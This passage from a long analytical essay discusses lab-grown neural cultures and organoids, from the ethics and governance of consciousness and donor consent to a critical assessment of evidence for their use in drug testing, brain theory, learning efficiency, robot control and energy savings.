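In the 2023 review, Kagan and colleagues object to ethicists' focus on organoids. They say it usually rests on the assumption that greater complexity alone may produce qualitatively different traits. But tissue varies continuously from simple layers to elaborate assemblies, and organoids themselves differ greatly in size, cell types and complexity. They argue that if complexity is what matters, ethicists need to say how much is enough, because calling tissue an "organoid" doesn't specify how complex it is.

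Neural cultures vary widely in size and maturity. Organoids in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard hold up to two million cells, more than 20 times as many as those from Johns Hopkins, and the oldest are seven years old. Zimmer reports that neurons in a five-year-old organoid resemble those of a kindergarten-age child. The flat culture in a CL1 has more cells than the Johns Hopkins organoids but fewer than Arlotta's largest, and it is much less mature than Arlotta's.

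The argument shows that shape is a poor boundary, but not that the two ends of the range are morally alike, since a gradual scale can connect very different things. If calling a culture an organoid doesn't determine its moral status, a sufficiently capable flat culture deserves the same scrutiny as an organoid of similar ability.

The review considers one possible measure, the Perturbational Complexity Index (PCI), which researchers developed to assess consciousness in people, including patients who cannot respond. They stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response across the scalp and calculate how far the recording can be compressed. In someone who is awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, so it compresses poorly and the score is high. In dreamless sleep or under many anaesthetics, the response stays local or is much the same everywhere,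 and the score falls.

Kagan and colleagues accept that the index may have some merit in humans but find no evidence that it is appropriate for cells in a dish. They argue that several kinds of system would score higher after stimulation, and that not all of them could reasonably count as conscious. The index works in people because researchers could check it against people's own reports of whether they had been conscious. A culture cannot give such reports, so a high score might reflect only a complicated network, and a low score would not rule out consciousness. The review applies similar caution to measures based on general theories of consciousness.

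Behaviour is no easier to interpret. Some people with damage to the brain's visual areas have blindsight, which means they can respond to things they report not seeing. The review cites patients who perform fairly complex actions without perceiving the relevant stimulus. It uses this example to argue that performing a function is not enough to make a system conscious, so a culture's success at Pong does not show that it experiences anything. The example supports that conclusion, but it cannot show that a culture has no experience at all, because people with blindsight are conscious in other respects.

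Even a reliable test of consciousness would not show how much a system matters morally. The review discusses the view that moral status depends mainly on "evaluative sophistication", the capacity for a wide range of experiences that feel good or bad. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, rather than whether they can reason or talk. On this view, an SBI system with human-like intelligence would not automatically have moral status, but the authors add that the architecture needed for such intelligence might also support richer experiences.

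The bioethicist Insoo Hyun also thinks suffering is the more important question. Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford created a hard case when it built an "assembloid", a set of joined organoids, to study pain. It links four regions of the nervous system's pain pathway. When the researchers exposed its sensory neurons to the molecule that makes chillies hot, signals travelled along the pathway. A mutation that makes people highly sensitive to pain made the regions fire more closely in sync. Hyun told Zimmer that today's assembloids are too simple to suffer. He would worry more about memory and "a continuity of experience", which might allow a larger assembloid to remember pain signals and dread their return.

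By that standard DishBrain raises little concern, since its cultures seemed to start afresh in each session. But lasting memory is one of OI researchers' goals. If Hyun is right, such memory could give more complex cultures both greater ability and greater moral standing. An engineered circuit might make it easier to gain the ability without the moral standing, because its builder could try to leave out whatever supports suffering, though nobody yet knows what that is.

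### Who should set the limits, and when

Given this uncertainty, Kagan and colleagues favour anticipatory governance. They recommend it when nobody can yet reliably predict a technology's risks and specialists may not even agree on what the technology is. Under this approach, researchers consult the public and other interested groups while the work proceeds, try to foresee morally significant developments, and adjust the rules as evidence comes in. Kagan and colleagues prefer this to "overly precautious and prohibitive measures", which they think give too little weight to the possible benefits. They also argue that only further development of SBI is likely to produce the knowledge needed to identify the right measures, so an early ban would prolong the uncertainty.

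This is a reasonable case for continuing with today's systems but a weaker guide to when to stop, because the same experiment may both create a capacity for suffering and first reveal it. The review does not specify what finding should halt an experiment or who would have the authority to halt it. Kagan's shares and patents make the lack of a named authority more serious.

*Playing Brains*, a 2023 paper on the ethics of DishBrain, argues for precaution from Kagan's own theoretical starting point. Like Kagan, it holds that what matters is whether such a system can have conscious experiences, and it adopts the free energy framework that his team used to design the feedback. It combines this framework with a theory of consciousness by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and Karl Friston, in which feelings register how well a system is keeping its free energy down. The paper concludes that DishBrain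 itself may not be conscious but that refined versions very possibly could be, and it defends the precautionary principle on that basis.

Their argument depends on a disputed theory. It is still awkward for Kagan's team, because if Solms and Friston are right, a culture complex enough to feel anything would presumably feel the random pulses after a miss as bad.

In *The need for a global effort*, published in November 2025, the organoid researchers Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025) called for a continuing international process to monitor and advise their field. The 17 authors include neuroscientists, ethicists and lawyers. According to the abstract, the process would collect information on research with human neural organoids, promote discussion of the ethics and "offer guidance when needed". This is far milder than a moratorium and has much in common with anticipatory governance. It also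 resembles the "embedded ethics" of the OI paper, in which ethicists, scientists and members of the public examine the research together and feed their conclusions back into it. The main difference is that an international body would watch the whole field, whereas an embedded team advises its own project.

Pașca does not share Kagan's vocabulary. He told Zimmer that "attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous". He supports oversight without accepting the field's larger claims, and wants it based on what organoids are rather than on the hopes and fears surrounding them.

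One reason for the call is a gap in existing rules. The legal scholar Henry Greely, another author, observed in The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025) that review boards protect human subjects and separate committees protect laboratory animals, but organoids are neither. Another reason is past experience with waiting. Hyun, who helped write guidelines on organoids for the International Society for Stem Cell Research, told Hamilton (2025) that the group had taken a "let's-wait-and-see" attitude several years earlier, when the need seemed less pressing.

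About 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others met at Asilomar, California, days after the call appeared. They found existing mechanisms insufficient and set out what an oversight system should do, but left questions about its structure for further work, according to Stanford's *Report from the 2025 Asilomar Conference* (2026). In Britain, a working group of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found gaps that leave researchers and oversight bodies without clear guidance, as its chair explains in Progress Educational Trust's *securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids*. In October 2026 the council announced a Stakeholder Alliance to write best-practice guidance for the UK.

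These efforts are all framed around neural organoids or assembloids. If their scope follows that wording, they would cover a small organoid in a university laboratory but might not cover a commercial device with eight times as many neurons in a flat layer. Kagan's continuum argument is a good reason to define the scope by what the tissue can do.

Donor consent is a more immediate problem, because the cells in these systems come from people. Kagan and colleagues expect informed consent to be especially difficult for SBI because its functions may become so complex. They want donors to understand the specific implications, have time to reflect and be able to negotiate fair terms. They do not regard this as a barrier to research, since giving skin, saliva or blood carries little risk and the field needs few donors. But with so few donors, each person's consent covers many uses, including some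 that nobody had thought of when it was given. Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids* raises the question of whether donors should be told whenever new techniques allow more complex uses of their cells. Montojo (2026), in *From Principles to Practice*, still lists what donors should know among the field's open questions.

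## The proposed uses and the evidence for them

What donors are consenting to depends on which uses are developed, and Kagan expects them in a rough order. Drug tests, disease models and experiments on theories of the brain come first, because even a culture that performs modestly is useful for them. Robotics and low-energy computing come later. The 2023 review gives no dates, but Kagan (2023) was a little more specific in his talk *Brain cells in an in vitro dish as an information processing device*, when the host asked for a ten-year roadmap.

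Kagan expected the next few years to bring mainly drug discovery and disease modelling, followed by some very simple real-world applications. He would not predict beyond that, and he withheld some milestones to protect intellectual property. The most concrete milestone he shared was the CL1, which he hoped to have in prototype within a month. He wanted outsiders to be able to build a task like Pong in days or even hours, when his own team had needed 18 months. He thought progress might speed up as more laboratories joined in, but acknowledged that it might slow once the field had used up the decades of research behind its early results.

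The CL1 did reach the market, but the uses themselves need separate evidence, and it is uneven.

### Drug tests and disease models

Laboratories usually judge a neural culture by whether its cells survive and how much they fire. Kagan and colleagues want tests to measure the function of neural tissue, which is to process information and respond to it. A drug that calms overactive cells might look effective but leave them unable to learn. In the assay Kagan and colleagues propose, researchers would connect neurons made from a patient's cells to a task, add a drug at several doses and measure whether performance improves.

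Kagan's team tried this with the NGN2 cultures that had shown seizure-like activity and failed to improve at Pong. In the talk, Kagan reported early results with several anti-seizure drugs. Carbamazepine reduced the activity most reliably, and its effect on learning rose with the dose up to a peak. In the full study, which Watmuff and colleagues at Cortical Labs published in 2025, the overactive neurons learned the game only after drug treatment.

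This is good evidence that the assay can detect a drug's effect, but weaker evidence that it adds anything to counting spikes, because the drug that best reduced firing also restored learning. A better test would compare two drugs that reduce firing equally but affect patients' thinking differently, to see whether cells treated with them perform differently in the game. The disease model is also crude, since epilepsy can have many causes besides a shortage of inhibitory neurons.

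Kagan puts the success rate of novel drugs at about 1%, and argues that raising it by one percentage point would double it and might draw drug companies back to brain diseases. To double the rate, a Pong assay would have to pass good drugs about twice as often as bad ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs would work in patients, and that the assay passes 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Then 8 good drugs and 396 bad ones go forward, and the success rate among them is 8/404, or about 2%. This requirement is modest, but to find out whether the assay meets it, someone would have to run it on a large set of drugs that have already succeeded or failed in trials.

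Noise is a practical obstacle to testing drugs by their effect on learning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, an experiment needs roughly 16/d² independent samples in each group. In the Pong experiment, living cultures differed from cell-free arrays by 0.83 standard deviations for human cells and 0.55 for mouse cells, so detecting differences that large would take about 23 and 53 cultures per group. A drug's effect will often be smaller, and an effect half as large needs four times as many cultures. Counting spikes is much cheaper, so the learning test probably makes most sense as a second stage for drugs that have already passed simpler tests.

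Cultures of human neurons could also replace some animal experiments. Kagan and colleagues consider it hard to justify killing animals for their neurons when alternatives exist. But cultures cannot fully replace animals in drug testing, because a dish of neurons has no liver to break a drug down and no barrier between blood and brain to keep it out. Researchers can use the dish to test how neurons respond to a drug, but not whether the drug is safe for a whole body.

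The human cells have to come from a wide enough range of people. The 2023 review notes that most existing stem-cell lines come from donors of European ancestry, and drugs tested only on those lines could work less well in everyone else. Carbamazepine, for example, is much more likely to cause a severe skin reaction in people with a gene variant found mainly in those of Asian descent. Tests on neurons in a dish would not reveal that risk, because the reaction involves the immune system, but they might reveal inherited differences in how neurons respond to drugs.

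### Testing theories of the brain

Kagan's main example here is criticality, a balance between activity that dies out and activity that keeps growing. If each spike triggers σ further spikes on average, 100 spikes become about 35 after ten steps when σ is 0.9 and about 260 when σ is 1.1. Activity stays level only when σ is 1, and some theorists think networks transmit the most information near this point. Researchers have linked criticality to attention, intelligence and the effects of drugs, but they can rarely tell what causes it in a living brain.

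In DishBrain, cultures moved closer to criticality when they played than when they rested, by several standard measures. Cultures closer to criticality tended to score better, although the correlation was only moderate. In the same study, published in 2023, cultures could also approach criticality without learning if they received the game signals but no feedback on their actions. Kagan concludes that criticality is a basic result of receiving structured information, and that it is necessary for learning but not sufficient.

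The evidence that criticality is insufficient for learning is stronger than the evidence that it is necessary. Some cultures were near criticality and still did not learn, which shows that it is insufficient. To show that it is necessary, researchers would have to push a culture away from criticality, perhaps with a drug, leave the game unchanged and see whether learning stopped. Kagan also stresses that the team could tell 92% of the time, from network activity, whether a culture was playing or resting, but the analysis may simply have detected the stimulation pulses, since resting cultures received none.

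The same problem affects part of a later analysis of the Pong recordings. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the activity at different electrodes rose and fell together. The network looked very different in play and at rest, as expected when only play involves pulses. Their comparison within sessions is more useful. Between the first and last two minutes of play, correlations among 30 representative electrodes grew stronger and separate clusters became better connected, while resting cultures showed no such change. The mere presence of pulses cannot explain this change, because they were there from the start. Prolonged stimulation could still have caused it without any learning, and ruling that out would require a comparison with cultures that received the pulses but no useful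 feedback.

### Learning from little experience

Khajehnejad and colleagues also provide the main evidence for sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. They compared the cultures with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. DQN estimates how much future reward each action will bring, while A2C and PPO adjust the choice of actions more directly. The cultures played an average of about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the team gave each algorithm 70. They trained 150 separate networks for each algorithm and averaged the results.

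Under this limit the cultures made more hits per rally than any algorithm, and only the cultures improved significantly on that measure during the session. Results for long rallies (at least three hits in a row) were mixed. In the last 15 minutes the human cultures did not do significantly better than any algorithm, and in one version A2C beat them.

The team gave the cultures and the algorithms the same number of rallies but different input. The cultures received a signal that gave the ball's position relative to the paddle. The team gave the algorithms three kinds of input, partly to answer the objection that a whole image contains too many numbers to learn from quickly. As the paper describes them, all three differ from the cultures' signal.

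| Version | What the algorithm received | How it compares with the cultures' signal |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The difference between two successive frames of 40 × 40 pixels | Far more numbers, most of them irrelevant |
| Paddle and ball | The change in four coordinates between two frames | Movement, but not location |
| Ball only | The ball's distance, and its height in one of eight bands | No information about the paddle |

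The two simpler versions therefore left out the paddle's position, and a player who knows only where the ball is cannot reliably tell which way to move. Kagan told his audience that the algorithms did even worse when they received simpler information, as if this strengthened the case for biology. They may have done worse only because that information was not enough to play the game. A fairer version would give the algorithms two numbers, the ball's distance and its height relative to the paddle.

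The comparison was unequal in a second way, because each artificial network started untrained, whereas most of the cultures' sessions came from neurons that had played before (24 cultures supplied more than 260 sessions between them). This difference matters less if cultures start afresh each session, as the 2022 paper suggested.

The choice of algorithms for comparison also limits the result. All three date from before 2018 and need a lot of data. Khajehnejad and colleagues varied the algorithms' settings, but the outcome did not change. They also tested an agent based on Friston's theory, which learned faster than the standard algorithms. They did not test newer methods designed to learn from less data, such as EfficientZero, which in 2021 learned many Atari games from about two hours of play.

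When the team let the image-based algorithms keep training, all three eventually outplayed the cultures, after tens of thousands of rallies. Needing that many rallies is hardly a drawback in a game that a computer can simulate quickly. Sample efficiency is valuable where experience is slow or expensive to gain, as it is for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

### Control

Kagan thinks this advantage could eventually be useful in robots. People with impaired vision rely on guide dogs rather than robots, he argues, because dogs cope with places they have never seen, while machine-learning systems tend to fail when their surroundings change. A robot controlled by neurons might combine a reliable body with an adaptable brain. He advises against using biology for anything that has to be done the same way every time. Guide dogs show that neurons can do the job, but a dog has months of training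 and a whole brain that evolved for moving around, both of which an unstructured layer of neurons lacks.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of control so far, a collaboration between Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute reported in *Embodied Neurocomputation*. Cultures on CL1s steered a simulated agent around a six-by-six grid in search of food. A sensor reported whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward.

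Software turned the sensor's reading into a pulse rate at one group of electrodes in the middle of the array. With a range of 4 to 40 hertz, for example, "left" became 4 pulses a second, "ahead" 22 and "right" 40. Three other groups of electrodes stood for the three actions, and the agent took the action whose group recorded the most spikes relative to its resting level. Because every reading arrived at the same electrodes, the neurons had to turn differences in pulse rate into differences in where they fired. Feedback followed broadly the same pattern as in Pong.

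No part of the software learned during a run, but an optimiser had already searched 1,296 combinations of pulse rate, strength, duration and timing. The search used 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours of play, and left the team with 12 combinations that worked consistently. The table shows how often the action matched the sensor's reading over five episodes of 30 steps, with two-minute rests between episodes. Random choice would match 33% of the time.

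| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 3 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 39% | 36% | 53% |
| Best 10% | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| Worst 1% | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| Best 1%, with the action regions shuffled | 32% | 33% | 29% |
| No cells | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The best cultures also outscored DQN by 25% with the same number of steps, after the team had tried about 9,500 settings for the algorithm. DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up, and reached about 75% of the maximum score with up to 1,000 episodes. This is a better comparison than the Pong comparison because the task was simple and the team tuned the algorithm for short training.

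How much the neurons learned is less certain than the table suggests, because Zhou and colleagues picked out the best and worst results after seeing the scores. The table would show the same pattern if the cultures' activity merely drifted at random, because those that happened to drift towards the right actions would end up in the top group with rising accuracy, and those that drifted the other way would end up in the bottom group with falling accuracy. Shuffling the action regions does not rule this out, since the team had selected the recordings for doing well with the true arrangement. The team's report that good settings also worked in different cultures is stronger evidence, but an average over all the cultures using those 12 settings, chosen in advance, would be more convincing.

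The cultures had mostly become better at choosing when to go forward, so about two-thirds of the upward trend remained when the team swapped left and right in the best recordings. The food also appeared in the same places in every episode, so the experiment does not test whether the cultures can handle new surroundings, the ability that makes the guide dog attractive. Speed is another difficulty for robotics, because even at the best settings each step took two to four seconds of stimulation and then twice as long for feedback.

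The cultures needed more care than the CL1's design might suggest. Only one of the four experimental groups relied on the device's pump. In the other three, including both groups in the final stage, staff changed the medium by hand every day and used the device as a small incubator.

Kagan's colleagues at Cortical Labs carried out all of these studies, alone or with partners, so independent replication matters more than a demonstration with another game. The 2026 review *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* still lists measurable learning and reproducible findings among the field's future tasks.

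The grid experiment does offer a standard for judging more eye-catching demonstrations from 2026, such as neurons on a CL1 playing the video game Doom. A CL1 has so few electrodes that software has to reduce the game to a few signals for the neurons. If that software, or the software that reads the neurons' spikes, is learning, the score can rise without any change in the cells. Running the same software with no cells, and again with random spikes, shows how much the software can do alone.

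Tests of linked devices such as the 15-unit HIVE need a further baseline. If 15 independent cultures each gave the right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right 79% of the time, with no learning and no communication between them. A network of such cultures would have to beat 79% before its accuracy could count as evidence that they work together.

### Energy

The 2023 review compares the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with Japan's K supercomputer, which used 9.9 megawatts, or 495,000 times as much power, to perform 8.2 petaflops (8.2 quadrillion arithmetic operations a second). But K dates from 2011, and its efficiency was only 0.83 gigaflops per watt. JEDI, a German machine that led the Green500 ranking of efficient supercomputers in June 2025, delivers about 73 gigaflops per watt. At that efficiency, matching K's speed would take roughly 113 kilowatts, which is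 still thousands of times more than a brain uses but almost 90 times less than K needed.

The comparison also concerns a whole brain, and SBI uses a tiny fraction of one. The mixed cultures in the grid experiment started with 200,000 neurons. If each uses an equal share of the brain's power, the culture needs

20 W × 200,000 / 86,000,000,000 ≈ 47 microwatts

Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1s over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts. Keeping the neurons alive and communicating with them therefore takes nearly half a million times as much power as the neurons themselves use, which is about the ratio of K's power use to the brain's. If a CL1 has the 800,000 neurons that other papers report, the ratio is still about 120,000. A larger culture on the same equipment would improve the ratio, as long as the extra neurons did useful work.

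Zhou and colleagues note that a workstation with a graphics processor draws around 600 watts, but efficiency also depends on how long each system takes. At the best settings, a culture took 15 to 30 minutes to complete 150 steps in the grid, not counting rests, which comes to between 6 and 11 watt-hours. The workstation would use that much in about a minute. The DQN that the cultures beat had only eight hidden units, so even with four times as many episodes it would almost certainly finish well within the minute, and a much smaller computer could run it. Silicon therefore probably uses less energy on this task.

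No one seems to have published a measured comparison of this kind. Zhou and colleagues leave energy benchmarks to future work because, they say, nobody yet knows how to measure a culture's computing capacity. That is a good reason to avoid counting operations per watt, but researchers could still make a simpler measurement of the energy each system uses to reach the same score on the same task.
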